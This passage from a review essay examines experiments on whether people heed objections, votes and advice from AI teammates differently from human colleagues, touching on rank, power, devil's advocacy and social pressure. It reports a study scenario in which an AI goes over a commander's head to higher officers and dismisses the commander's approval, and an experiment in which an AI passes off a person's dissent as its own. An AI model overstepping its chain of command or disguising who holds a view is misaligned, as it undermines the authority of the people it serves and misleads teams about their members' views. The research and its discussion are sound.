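*AI, Take the Wheel* reports a more practical example, a trivia tournament in which expert teams settled on an answer before they saw what two AI teammates proposed. When one AI shared a team's wrong answer and the other had the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. This resembles Asch's finding that one ally helps people resist a group, except that here the ally helped the team keep a mistake. On a team with several agents, a sound challenge from one may fail because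 another has agreed with the person in charge.

Teams in the tournament also gave surprisingly little weight to the AIs' explanations. An observer noted what teams cited as they revised their answers. They cited agreement between the AIs for 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0%, and the AIs' explanations for only 4.4%. Agreement was probably a useful guide there, since different people had built the 16 AI systems in different ways.

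### Outvoted by two AIs

An AI with a vote can get its way without persuading anyone. Hu and four co-authors tested this with a bridge-design task. Each participant worked on a truss with two AI teammates, and all three had an equal vote on the team's design moves. The AIs outvoted the participant in some scenarios and agreed with them in others. The researchers also varied how well the AIs performed.

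Participants did not feel strong negative emotions about being outvoted as long as the team's choice turned out better than their own. Their confidence did not change consistently with whether the vote had improved on their own choice, so they did not reliably learn from the results when to trust their own judgment.

Even one AI that is often wrong could make the team perform considerably worse. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no decisions and works with two AIs that are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 86% of the time. If one of the AIs is instead right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 67% of the time, slightly less often than the person deciding alone.

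On some questions, the trivia teams' AIs could buzz in and answer without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI that did this badly, and the researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. An agent with an equal vote has some influence however poor its record, so it is important that teams can take that vote away.

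Calmly accepting a lost vote is also different from heeding the teammates who won it. An outvoted designer might think the AIs were right, or might still prefer the original idea and see no point in getting upset. The designer's next proposal would help show which, because someone who had been persuaded would build on the AIs' choice, while someone who was only complying would try to undo it. Since both teammates were AIs, the experiment can't show whether people would have minded more, or learned more, if two human colleagues had outvoted them.

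### When only the label changes

Unlike most of the other studies, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) includes a comparison with humans, but its experiment tests cooperation and contains no disagreement. The researchers put three people in a group with a computer-controlled fourth player, and told some groups that this player was human and others that it was an AI. The final sample had 236 people.

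In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each contributed token returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, so a player earned the most by keeping everything. But if all four contributed everything, each would end the round with 150 tokens instead of 100.

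The "AI" label made almost no difference to contributions. They were 0.4 tokens lower on average in the groups with an "AI", with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 lower to 2.95 higher. The whole interval is within the five-token margin that Mutzner and colleagues treated as equivalent, though they chose that margin after registering their study plan. People's contributions depended mainly on what they and the others had given in the previous round.

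In the survey, people with an "AI" in the group agreed slightly less that they had aligned their behaviour with what the others expected of them (p = .031). A machine's presence may weaken the pressure to conform, but the difference could also be chance, since answers to several other questions about trust, fairness and cohesion did not differ reliably.

The experiment was unlikely to find a large effect of the label because participants saw only the group's total contribution. The researchers programmed the fourth player to give everything, give nothing or match the group's average, and even these differences had no detectable effect on what people contributed. If people did not respond to a player who never gave anything, they had little reason to respond to its label. When a teammate challenges the group, by contrast, everyone knows who did it.

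The human majority may also have mattered. Mutzner and colleagues cite other work in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Their own result suggests that a group of people can add one AI and keep cooperating, but it is not evidence that the group would listen if the AI objected.

### An AI in the role of devil's advocate

Some groups assign a member to act as devil's advocate, arguing against whichever option the others prefer. A person in this role may end up isolated or disliked. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues gave the role to a language model. Groups made predictions about risk while the model questioned their conclusions. The groups examined the information more carefully without losing focus, and under some conditions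 they made better decisions.

Chiang later worked with Córdova and colleagues on the hiring experiment in which an AI system intervened in group chats. After each message, the system scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 and sent one only if the highest score was above 70. The score for playing devil's advocate rose when people agreed quickly without considering alternatives and nobody objected. Most participants saw at least one devil's advocate message.

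Groups with the system wrote about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice than groups without it, after adjusting for how much they talked, even though the system argued against early consensus. People may settle on a choice more readily once they have considered an alternative, but the summaries the system wrote could equally explain the agreement.

The system's objections weren't based on knowledge of which candidate was best, so some must have come when the group was already right. How often people change their minds is therefore a poor measure of a devil's advocate.

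Han and Martelaro's experiment suggests that the objections may matter more than who delivers them. They asked 45 design students to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reflected on their work unaided, while others followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The rest received two rounds of four objections from an AI agent, with each objection written from the standpoint of someone with a stake in the website.

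Students reported more reconsideration and made more improvements with either the agent or the written steps for finding objections than with unaided reflection. They also generated and discarded more ideas with the agent than with the written steps. So the written steps had much of the agent's effect. The students worked alone, knew that an AI had written the objections, and could throw out any that seemed irrelevant, so they faced much less pressure than a team member whose plan is challenged in front of colleagues.

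In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried AI counterarguments in groups whose members differed in rank and found that members became more satisfied with their decisions.

### Does an AI's dissent count as sincere?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that assigned dissent moves groups less than sincere dissent. One reason, according to research Han and Martelaro cite, is that people find it hard to argue for something they don't believe, so their arguments tend to be superficial. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) add that an appointed advocate cannot accurately represent objections that other members keep to themselves.

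Listeners also have good reason to discount an objection that someone was assigned to make. Suppose half of a team's plans are bad, and a sincere colleague objects to 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. An objection from that colleague raises the chance that a plan is bad from 50% to about 89%. An objection from a devil's advocate who objects to every plan leaves the chance at 50%, so the team can learn only from the advocate's arguments.

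Weak arguments should be less of a problem for an AI, because a language model can argue persuasively for whichever side it is given, as Jones's advisers did. An agent also has no friendships to lose by objecting. But people discount objections from a machine that objects to everything as much as they do from a person who does. Córdova's system objected because a group had agreed quickly, which is a reason to look again but not evidence that the choice is wrong.

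A monitoring agent that warns the crew only when it detects low airspeed is different from a devil's advocate. Its warning is informative because the agent would not have given it at normal airspeed, whether or not anyone would call the warning sincere. The crew needs to know what triggers the warning. If they think of the agent as a devil's advocate, they may discount a warning they should act on.

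Persistence may also persuade people less when it comes from a machine. Lee and Lee cite meta-analyses that link a minority's success to its consistency and its willingness to make sacrifices. A flight engineer who repeats a warning after the captain has told him to back off risks the captain's anger, and the others can take that as a sign of how worried he is. An AI agent risks nothing by repeating itself, so it would have to make up for this with better evidence or a record of speaking up only when something is wrong.

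*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how sincere people think an AI's dissent is, through comments from the same 127 participants. Some people with a lone dissenter dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. They changed their opinions when its reasoning was easier to check. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, other participants suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their own views.

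In fact, the researchers had assigned every agent's position, including the dissenter's. So people don't automatically assume that a machine was told to disagree, and a dissenting agent can seem independent when the other agents are more agreeable. We don't know how common this impression was, because the evidence comes from written comments that the researchers sorted into themes. In a clearer test, researchers would tell some groups that an agent opposes every plan and others that it objects only when it finds a fault. They would then do the same with a human colleague, keeping the objections identical.

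When an AI delivers a person's sincere objection, the group can also lose sight of the fact that a person holds it. In the 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, with 24 groups of four, one version of the system posted only counterarguments it had written itself. In the other, a member who disagreed with the rest could send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own among its other counterarguments. The rest of the group could not tell which objections came from a person.

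Lee and colleagues had expected this disguise to make the dissenting member feel safer. These members did take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied than when the AI produced only its own counterarguments. The researchers measured how members experienced the discussion, so their results don't show whether the disguised objections changed any decisions. If Nemeth's finding carries over, a group may also give little weight to a colleague's sincere objection because it mistakes it for a routine one from a machine.

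## Does it matter whose decision the AI challenges?

When a captain ignores a first officer's warning, the reason could be the first officer's lower rank or the captain's higher one. Some captains may dismiss objections from juniors but listen to another captain, while others may dismiss everyone's. It is hard to tell which by watching two colleagues, because whenever one is junior, the other is senior.

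An AI agent makes it easier to separate the challenger's rank from the rank of the person challenged. An airline could tell its crews that the agent ranks below the first officer, ranks level with the captain or has no set rank, without changing the captain's own rank. Researchers could then test whether captains heed the agent less than first officers do, and whether crews heed it less when it has a high rank. Most of the evidence so far is about unsolicited advice and recommendations. Only one of the experiments had an AI object to what a group was deciding.

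### People who feel powerful

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments on whether feeling powerful makes people less willing to take advice. All the advisers were human. In the first experiment, 107 students guessed three strangers' weights from photographs. Some then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, others about a time when someone had power over them, and the rest about a trip to the supermarket. All the students then saw the photographs again with another participant's guesses, which were all within 5% of the true weights, and guessed again.

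Students who had recalled having power ignored the advice completely in 65.6% of their judgments, compared with 34.2% for those who had written about the supermarket and 25.7% for those who had recalled someone else's power over them.

The next two experiments varied the adviser's skill. In the second, 132 students guessed how much money was in jars of coins, and some of their advisers had practised ten times with feedback. In the third, 199 students guessed weights with advice from someone who had scored either in the top 5% or about average in an earlier session. The table shows how often people ignored the advice completely.

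| Experiment and adviser | People who recalled having power | People who recalled being under someone's power |
|---|---|---|
| Second: no practice | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Second: ten practice rounds | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Third: average score | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Third: top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

People who felt powerless took the adviser's ability into account, but people who felt powerful did not. The evidence for this contrast was borderline in the second experiment (p = .056) and stronger in the third (p < .01). If captains respond like the powerful participants, improving an AI teammate's record would do little to make them heed the AI.

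Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people feel they are competing with an expert, and that this makes them surer of their own answer. In the third experiment, among people with an expert adviser, those who felt powerful reported feeling more competitive than those who felt powerless (5.70 compared with 4.32 on a seven-point scale). But they answered this question after giving their final estimates, so some may have reported feeling competitive to justify having ignored the expert.

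The fourth experiment is a better test because it changed how competitive people felt. All 202 participants recalled having power. Half expected to work with their adviser on a later task, and half expected to compete against them. Those expecting to compete ignored experts and average advisers about equally often (38.7% and 37.0%). Those expecting to cooperate ignored average advisers about as often (36%) but ignored experts only 15.1% of the time. This is encouraging for teams, whose members are supposed to cooperate.

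It is unclear how far these results apply to people who actually hold authority, because the participants only remembered having power. In the third experiment, people who wrote about having power over someone rated the power they felt at 5.27 on a seven-point scale, only slightly higher than the 4.73 from people who wrote about the supermarket. Such a small gap seems unlikely to produce the large differences in advice taking seen in the first experiment. Other researchers have questioned the data in several of Gino's other papers, though she denies wrongdoing. An independent group should repeat these experiments before anyone relies on the size of the effects.

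Senior people also tend to know more, which gives them a legitimate reason to take less advice. If a captain's estimates have half the error variance of a first officer's, the captain should count the first officer's estimate for only one third when averaging the two, so a captain who adjusts less than a junior would isn't necessarily arrogant. The writing task separates power from knowledge, because remembering power doesn't make anyone better at guessing how much something weighs.

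### Leaders who might lose their position

In a doctoral thesis, *The Inevitable Thucydides's Trap?*, Seljeseth (2018) gave students a leadership role instead of asking them to recall one. After a first round of estimates, the students learned that they would lead another participant in a later task, evaluate that person's work and divide the rewards. Some had a secure position, which they would keep whatever happened. Others had an insecure one and would swap places with their subordinate if the subordinate did better in the next round. Everyone then repeated the estimates with advice on the screen.

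In the first experiment, 179 students estimated the number of peas in a glass, with advice from an earlier participant. Insecure leaders gave the advice an average weight of 0.24, compared with 0.34 for secure leaders (p = .03). Students who expected to share control equally with a partner gave it 0.28, which did not differ reliably from either group. So there was no sign that secure power reduced advice taking, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Tost and colleagues.

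The second experiment, with 127 students, compared an average adviser with one from the top 5%. The third used a different task, in which 198 students saw four weeks of share prices for Norwegian companies and predicted the price a week later. Some believed their adviser was a top-performing person, and others believed it was an equally good algorithm. In all three experiments, the advice was the correct answer.

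| Experiment and adviser | Weight given by secure leaders | Weight given by insecure leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Second: average person | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Second: top 5% person | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Third: top 5% person | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Third: top 5% algorithm | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Secure leaders gave the algorithm about as much weight as the person. Insecure leaders gave the algorithm much more weight than the person, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = .01). On this evidence, an AI's influence relative to a human colleague's depends partly on the person it advises.

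Seljeseth argues that leaders who fear for their position avoid human advice because taking it could make them look less competent than the adviser. A machine isn't trying to rise in the hierarchy, so following its advice doesn't carry that risk. Another possible explanation is that insecure leaders, who could lose their role by being inaccurate, worked harder to find the best source and decided that an algorithm would be better at predicting share prices. The second experiment counts against this, because leaders who mainly wanted to be accurate should also have given more weight to a human expert, and the insecure ones hardly did. However, the evidence that secure and insecure leaders differed in their response to expertise was weak (p = .08).

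The human adviser was not much of a rival either. The advice came from a stranger in an earlier session, while the subordinate was the one who might take the leader's place. An insecure leader might resist a correction from the subordinate much more strongly, and a machine's advantage might then be larger, but none of the three experiments tested this.

Insecure leaders moved about a quarter of the way toward the human adviser and a little less than halfway toward the algorithm. BI Norwegian Business School's *Why some leaders find it so difficult to listen to advice* (2019), a popular summary of the thesis, overstates this result in a heading that describes them as listening to machines "rather than" people. With a top performer as the adviser, the leaders would have done better to move more than halfway in both cases.

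The thesis also includes a three-wave survey of real leaders and the people who worked for them. When leaders felt that their position was under threat, their followers were more likely to think that speaking up was futile. This seemed to be because threatened leaders thought their followers were less competent, not because they doubted their followers' good intentions. The survey did not include AI advisers and can't establish causation, but it suggests that the problem exists outside the laboratory.

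Even if insecure leaders preferred a machine's advice in 2018, they may not now. Seljeseth wrote that computers do not compete for positions, "at least for now". A manager who expects an AI agent to take over the job could easily see it as a rival, and might then resist its advice more than a colleague's. The experiments could not test this, because none of the leaders in them stood to lose their position to a machine.

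### Three seniors, one junior and an AI

Seljeseth proposes that people trying to influence an insecure leader could present their advice as computer-generated. Lee and colleagues tested something similar in an experiment where an AI could pass off a member's dissent as its own, although the senior members had no reason to fear for their positions. Theirs is also the only one of these experiments in which an AI argued against people who outranked a colleague.

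The researchers randomly divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. Groups discussed whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Seniors read that they were responsible for the company's stability, while juniors read that they had to prove themselves by making bold decisions. These instructions reliably led the seniors to prefer a cautious option and the juniors a riskier one. The seniors could also decide together whether the junior deserved a bonus, so a junior who annoyed them risked losing it. In the end, the researchers paid everyone the same.

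Each group held two 20-minute discussions by text chat, one with an AI and one without. In half the groups, the AI gave only its own counterarguments, while in the other half it also relayed the junior's private dissent without the seniors' knowledge. The AI posted after every eight messages, usually asking a gentle question, and a label showed whether each message came from a senior, the junior or the AI.

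The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, but this may not be due to rank, because three people would usually outvote one even if all four were equals. Separating the effect of rank from that of numbers would require groups with a senior dissenter or with no ranks. Neither option was objectively correct, so the figure also doesn't show that the seniors were wrong to keep to their choice. Because it covers the whole experiment, it can't show how often the AI's objections changed a decision.

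The clearest effects were on the juniors. Psychological safety here means how free people feel to disagree and how well they think others listen to them.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Junior's dissent reworded as the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

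The seniors' ratings barely changed. Juniors in groups where the AI reworded their dissent did not send more messages than other juniors. They typed about 23% more text than juniors without an AI, but this difference was not reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used this version, so a few unhappy people could have changed the averages considerably.

Interviews help explain why the disguise backfired. The juniors knew which of the AI's messages contained their own ideas, so they felt ignored when the seniors passed over those messages. One said it was intimidating to hear the AI give their opinion and then see it have no effect. When the seniors ignored an argument the AI had come up with itself, they weren't ignoring a junior's idea. Some juniors also found the AI's dissent reassuring because it meant they weren't the only one disagreeing.

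Some seniors admitted discounting the AI because it wasn't a person. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said, and another thought its words carried less weight. These remarks are the experiment's most direct evidence that labeling a teammate as an AI can weaken its objections. But the senior who ignored the AI also complained that it asked arbitrary questions unconnected to the discussion. Others noticed that its position shifted with the group's consensus, which made it less credible. These seniors might also have lost patience with a human colleague who behaved this way. At least one senior, however, welcomed the AI's suggestion to consider another option.

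Lee and colleagues did not compare identical objections under human and AI names. When juniors spoke for themselves, the others saw the juniors' own words immediately. When juniors used the AI, they had to wait for its turn, and their point appeared in more formal language among its routine counterarguments. Any difference in how seniors responded could therefore be due to timing or wording. Several participants thought they would have paid closer attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person, but people do not always predict accurately what they would have done. The researchers recommend testing the same messages with both labels.

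The results are at least compatible with Seljeseth's, because the seniors had no reason to fear losing their position, and secure leaders in the share price experiment showed no clear preference for a machine's advice. Relabelling a junior's objection might still help when the person in charge feels threatened. However, the junior would probably mind if the objection failed, and the relabelling would mislead the rest of the team about what their colleagues think.

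A more open approach would be to make the group respond. Lee and colleagues suggest asking every member for a short reply to the AI's point before a vote, or for a new rating of the options. That would make it harder to ignore the AI completely. It could also produce token replies, so researchers would need to check whether anyone reconsidered the decision.

The experiment does not show whether seniors resist an AI's challenge more than juniors do. The system was built to question the majority, who were seniors, so it rarely had reason to argue against a junior. One participant said the AI's constant arguing made them see the seniors' point of view again. A proper comparison would require the AI to challenge juniors' decisions as often and as well as it challenges seniors'.

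### Giving the AI a rank

Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, varied the AI's rank while keeping the human's rank at two stars. Their 31 participants each completed 24 short trials of a simple air traffic control game, guiding aircraft past a danger zone to a landing strip.

A software teammate recommended routes to players, who could accept, reject or ignore them, or steer the aircraft themselves. The teammate had one, two or three stars, which made it a subordinate, a peer or a superior. It appeared either as a man in army green who spoke a greeting or as a silent machine. Every version had the same error rates.

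Players followed recommendations from humanlike subordinates more often than from humanlike superiors. The researchers had expected the opposite, since soldiers tend to trust higher ranks. The odds that players accepted a recommendation were 1.53 times as high with a one-star humanlike agent as with a three-star one. With machine-like agents, the odds were 1.68 times as high for one star and 1.86 times as high for two stars as for three. Players accepted recommendations in only about 21% of the recorded responses, so an odds ratio of 1.53 is roughly the difference between accepting 18% and accepting 25%.

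This is a small study, and its central result is less certain than those ratios suggest. The analysis appears to treat 8,195 responses as independent, although they came from 31 people. It is also unclear whether players saw their teammates as differing in rank. After each trial, players rated whether the teammate had been a leader or a follower, and they gave all six versions almost the same rating. Gall and Stanton therefore advise caution about any finding on rank. They suspect that the question measured how the agent performed rather than what its stars meant to people. Some players did mention the stars in their comments, and one said they had trusted the ranks at first but later went by the situation.

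The way the researchers counted responses is also a problem. They recorded 3,231 responses with three-star agents and only 2,235 with one-star agents, although players completed the same number of trials with each. They counted rejecting a recommendation, ignoring it and taking manual control all as a lack of trust. If players had accepted the same number of recommendations from each rank, the unequal totals alone would have produced an odds ratio of about 1.6 in favour of the one-star agents. Players may therefore have accepted just as many recommendations from their superiors but steered more aircraft themselves. That could be a reaction to rank, but it is different from rejecting a superior's advice.

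The findings on blame suggest that a high rank could hurt an agent. Players blamed three-star humanlike agents more than one-star ones, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and some explained that they had expected more from three stars. If a title raises expectations, the same mistake will be more disappointing. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar reaction when people who expected too much of a forecasting model saw its errors. If an organisation gives its AI an impressive title, people may therefore listen to it less after its first few mistakes.

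Gall and Stanton also cite a study of a maze game in which people rated a robot that followed them as more competent and trustworthy than one that led them. This fits Gall and Stanton's own result, but ratings don't show whose objections people would act on. Neither finding shows whether people prefer low-ranked agents in general or prefer to outrank whoever advises them. To find out, researchers would have to vary the players' stars as well as the agent's. If a one-star agent persuades four-star players more than a three-star agent does, the effect depends on the agent's own rank, since those players outrank both agents.

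People have a reason to resist an AI that ranks above them, since having one as a boss may lower their status. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies in which people thought that having an algorithm as a manager meant lower status than having a human one. In the first, 229 full-time workers imagined that an AI had replaced their boss, and expected others to respect them less. The later studies suggest that this is because people take management by an algorithm as a sign that the work is simple. The pattern held when a language model, GPT-3, gave participants real instructions, feedback and payments.

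How much face people lose by heeding a machine may thus depend on its position. A leader may lose none by taking a hint from an algorithm, as in Seljeseth's account, while someone who has to answer to an algorithm may lose a lot. But Jago and colleagues measured status, not obedience, so it is only a guess that people would heed an AI superior less. They might still comply outwardly because it controls their pay.

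An AI with no formal rank can gain some authority by reporting to people who have rank. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people a scenario in which a military commander asks an AI for weather advice and the AI also sends its analysis to higher-ranking officers. Twenty of the 28 thought this was bad behaviour, often because the AI had acted without permission or bypassed the chain of command. Five had mixed feelings, generally because the AI seemed to be acting for safety reasons. The AI in the story also declares that the commander's approval is inconsequential, which probably made people judge it more harshly.

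People may resent being bypassed and still comply. Seljeseth suggests that insecure leaders might be unusually willing to follow advice from someone who outranks them, because that person may decide whether they keep their job. A captain who knows that the chief pilot will see every warning could abandon a landing for the same reason. The captain would be deferring to the chief pilot more than believing the warning, and might not heed it if nobody else would see it.

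Many agents at work have no clear rank, and people disagree about what it should be. One manager quoted in *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) could see a benefit in an agent that criticised their behaviour when no colleague was willing to. Another participant would strongly dislike career feedback from any agent.

### An experiment that varies both ranks

Of these experiments, Seljeseth's third comes closest to varying both the source of a challenge and the recipient's position. But all its participants were leaders, they received advice rather than objections, and the algorithm had no rank. Han, Ma and Zong (2025), in *Leader Reaction Mechanisms to Employee-Generative AI Suggestions*, propose studies of how leaders respond to suggestions from employees and from AI. Their proposal has no data yet, and because it focuses on leaders, it would not show how the same suggestions affect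 people in lower positions.

A suitable experiment could have three people run a simulated rescue mission, with one commander and two assistants chosen by lot so that rank is unrelated to skill. Each person would need to make a separate but equally difficult decision, such as which of several routes a vehicle should take. Otherwise, a difference between ranks might be due only to the decisions they were given.

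After someone announces a choice, a fourth team member would object in writing. As in a fair test of the synthetic pilot, the objections would be the same whether teams believed they came from a person or an AI, and some would be wrong. The researchers would also tell some teams that the objector ranked above the commander and others that it ranked below the assistants. The objector should have no control over anyone's pay, so that people could overrule it without penalty.

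Besides counting how often people changed or rechecked their route, the researchers should ask each person privately afterwards which route they thought was better, to tell whether people were persuaded or only went along. In some teams, an assistant could also replace the commander after a poor mission. That would show whether commanders' insecurity about their role affects how they respond when challenged in front of the person who might replace them.

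Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose assistants heed 60% of objections whether a person or an AI makes them, while commanders heed 40% of a person's and 30% of an AI's. The gap is then 10 percentage points among commanders and zero among assistants. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 730 independent decisions in each of the four combinations of role and objector, or roughly 2,900 in all. If the commanders' gap were 20 points, about 700 decisions in all would be enough. Each person could make several decisions, but these would add less information than the same number made by different people, because a commander who rejects one objection is likely to reject others. Varying the objector's rank or the security of the commander's position would require still more teams.

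The two most relevant sets of findings lead to different predictions for this experiment. If Seljeseth is right about why leaders avoid advice, insecure commanders should heed the AI more often than the person, while secure commanders should heed both about equally often. If the seniors who told Lee and colleagues that they had ignored the AI were typical, and did so because it was labeled an AI rather than because its questions were odd, secure commanders should heed the AI less often than the person.

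## Why would the same objection get a different hearing from a machine?

Suppose an AI agent and a first officer object to a descent in the same words at the same moment. If the captain treats the objections differently, the reason must be something the captain believes, feels or remembers about the source. Researchers have proposed several explanations, not all of which predict that the same objection would count for more.

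| Explanation | Predicted response to a machine's objection, compared with a colleague's |
|---|---|
| People apply human social rules to computers | About the same |
| People think machines are more objective | Better, especially if the agent seems mechanical |
| Ignoring a machine offends nobody | Worse |
| Criticism from a machine feels different | Better if it shames people less, worse if it angers them more |
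| False alarms teach people to stop listening | Worse if the machine objects without cause more often |
| People respond to manners | The same if both are equally polite |
| People respond to an official title | Depends on whether the organization calls it a tool or an employee |

The first and third explanations conflict most directly. If people automatically extend social courtesies to computers, as the first holds, they should be somewhat reluctant to dismiss one, but the third assumes they feel no reluctance. The tests tend to support the third. The best-supported explanation is that people respond to a machine's record if they can see it. However, most of the tests concern advice, conformity or criticism of past work, not objections to a decision.

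### Courtesy toward computers

The theory that computers are social actors grew out of experiments by Clifford Nass and his colleagues in the 1990s. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the best-known one, from 1994. A computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them, then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the computer on the same machine gave it 5.6 out of 10 on average, while those who used an identical machine in the next room gave it 4.5. The students seemed to be polite to the computer, much as people are when someone asks for an opinion of his or her own work.

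Nass and his colleagues argued that human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, so people respond to social cues automatically, even if they know a lot about computers. If so, the effect should have lasted, but when Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people instead of 20, both groups gave the computer the same score, 5.7. She suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new.

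Her participants might also have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite on both. Their ratings were closer to the original study's polite score than to its franker one, although students 30 years apart may use a rating scale differently. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots because they are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. In any case, people's politeness to a computer in a questionnaire is weak evidence about whether they would heed its challenges.

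A test with robots is more informative because it included a human group for comparison. Bruce Bower reported in *Science News* that 60 British adults who took a version of Asch's line-matching test usually went along when three people agreed on a wrong answer, but not when three robots did. Because the right answer was obvious, the difference suggests that people felt little need to fit in with robots. They were right to ignore the robots in this experiment, but the same indifference would also make them less likely to heed a robot's valid objection.

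Social pressure can't be the whole explanation. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which people conformed more to an AI than to a human when counting, but more to the human when interpreting images. If people cared only about avoiding offence, the human should have had more influence on both tasks. People's beliefs about whether the AI or the human was better at each task seem to have mattered more.

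People speak less carefully to machines. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which people softened their words for human partners but were more direct with an AI, and their politeness faded faster with the AI. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rated users as blunt in 81.5% and polite in 5.6%. "Blunt" meant terse commands that neither softened the request nor acknowledged what the AI had written. The analysis did not include conversations between people, and some of these users may be just as curt with colleagues. A curt user may also take advice readily, so these figures show at most that people feel free to dismiss an AI.

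Jones and colleagues provide some evidence that this freedom makes little difference in a text chat. In their fourth experiment, they told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor". About half of those who talked to a human adviser believed afterwards that it was an AI. On the last question, the human advisers persuaded 51% of one group and 47% of the other, when participants were grouped by whether they believed this, and the difference was not reliable. If people found it much easier to refuse a machine, those who thought they were talking to one should have been persuaded noticeably less often.

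But the comparison included only 123 people, so it could easily have missed a gap of 10 percentage points. Participants also formed their own beliefs about the adviser, and being persuaded may have influenced those beliefs. More importantly, refusing an anonymous stranger in a chat window has almost no consequences, whereas a captain who snubs the first officer may have to sit beside that person for another four hours. Experiments with strangers therefore probably understate the social pressure that a human colleague can exert and a machine can't.

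### Humanlike agents

If machines exert no social pressure, designers might try to create it by giving them names, voices and friendly personalities. According to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*, Sidney Scott-Sharoni ran four experiments for her doctoral research, expecting people to listen more to agents they liked. Her results suggest that these features can backfire.

In the first of four studies, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, an AI voice agent took part in moral judgments, such as what to do after a restaurant undercharges you. People liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more. In the third, people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other.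 They became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent but not with a robotic one. In the last, a self-driving car simulation, people didn't consistently obey either kind of agent.

Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, a tendency to see machines as more objective than people. By extension, people would heed a machine's objection more than a colleague's. We would expect the opposite if people ignore machines because doing so has no consequences for them. Her experiments can't show which explanation is right because, according to the Georgia Tech account, she compared agents with one another, not with people. The first experiment's result is also a correlation, so people who were sure of their own answers might have had other reasons for finding the agent humanlike.

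The game suggests another explanation, because Scott-Sharoni had expected people to retaliate against a humanlike agent that failed to cooperate. People may apply social rules to such agents after all, including retaliating against someone who wrongs them. They might then treat an agent with a human name and voice somewhat more politely, but also resent it more when it contradicts them.

In Schreuter's study, by contrast, an assistant tried to influence people's answers in a general knowledge quiz, using text, a robotic voice or a humanlike voice. People conformed significantly more often to the humanlike voice than to text. This doesn't quite contradict Scott-Sharoni, since a voice may be harder to ignore than writing. Still, it would be premature to make a warning system sound robotic in the hope that crews will obey it.

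### Shame and anger

An objection implies that someone may be wrong, which can hurt. If criticism from a machine hurts less, people should find it easier to accept. Seljeseth similarly argues that insecure leaders take a machine's advice because the machine isn't a rival. But criticism from a machine might also seem presumptuous or unfair, and people may not listen if it makes them angry.

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Shame or Anger?*, asked 265 full-time workers in China to read about Chen Yu, an employee criticized for failing to meet expectations at work. In one version the criticism came from a leader, Li Ming, and in the other from an AI evaluation system, AX-300. Participants rated how Chen Yu would feel.

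| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Criticism from the leader | Criticism from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 3.57 | 2.88 |
| Anger | 2.05 | 2.25 |

The difference in shame is much larger than the difference in anger. Dividing each difference by its pooled standard deviation gives an effect size of about 0.89 for shame and 0.27 for anger. The paper lists the effect sizes as 0.78 and 0.76, but those are the pooled standard deviations of the ratings. Both anger ratings are also well below the middle of the scale, so participants didn't expect Chen Yu to be very angry with either source.

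The experiment supports the idea that a machine's criticism is less shaming, but participants were guessing how somebody else would feel. The leader also outranked Chen Yu, so some of the shame may have come from being criticised by a superior, and a peer might cause less. Finally, the criticism concerned work Chen Yu had already done. An objection to a plan gives the person a chance to avoid the failure, which could make it less shameful to accept.

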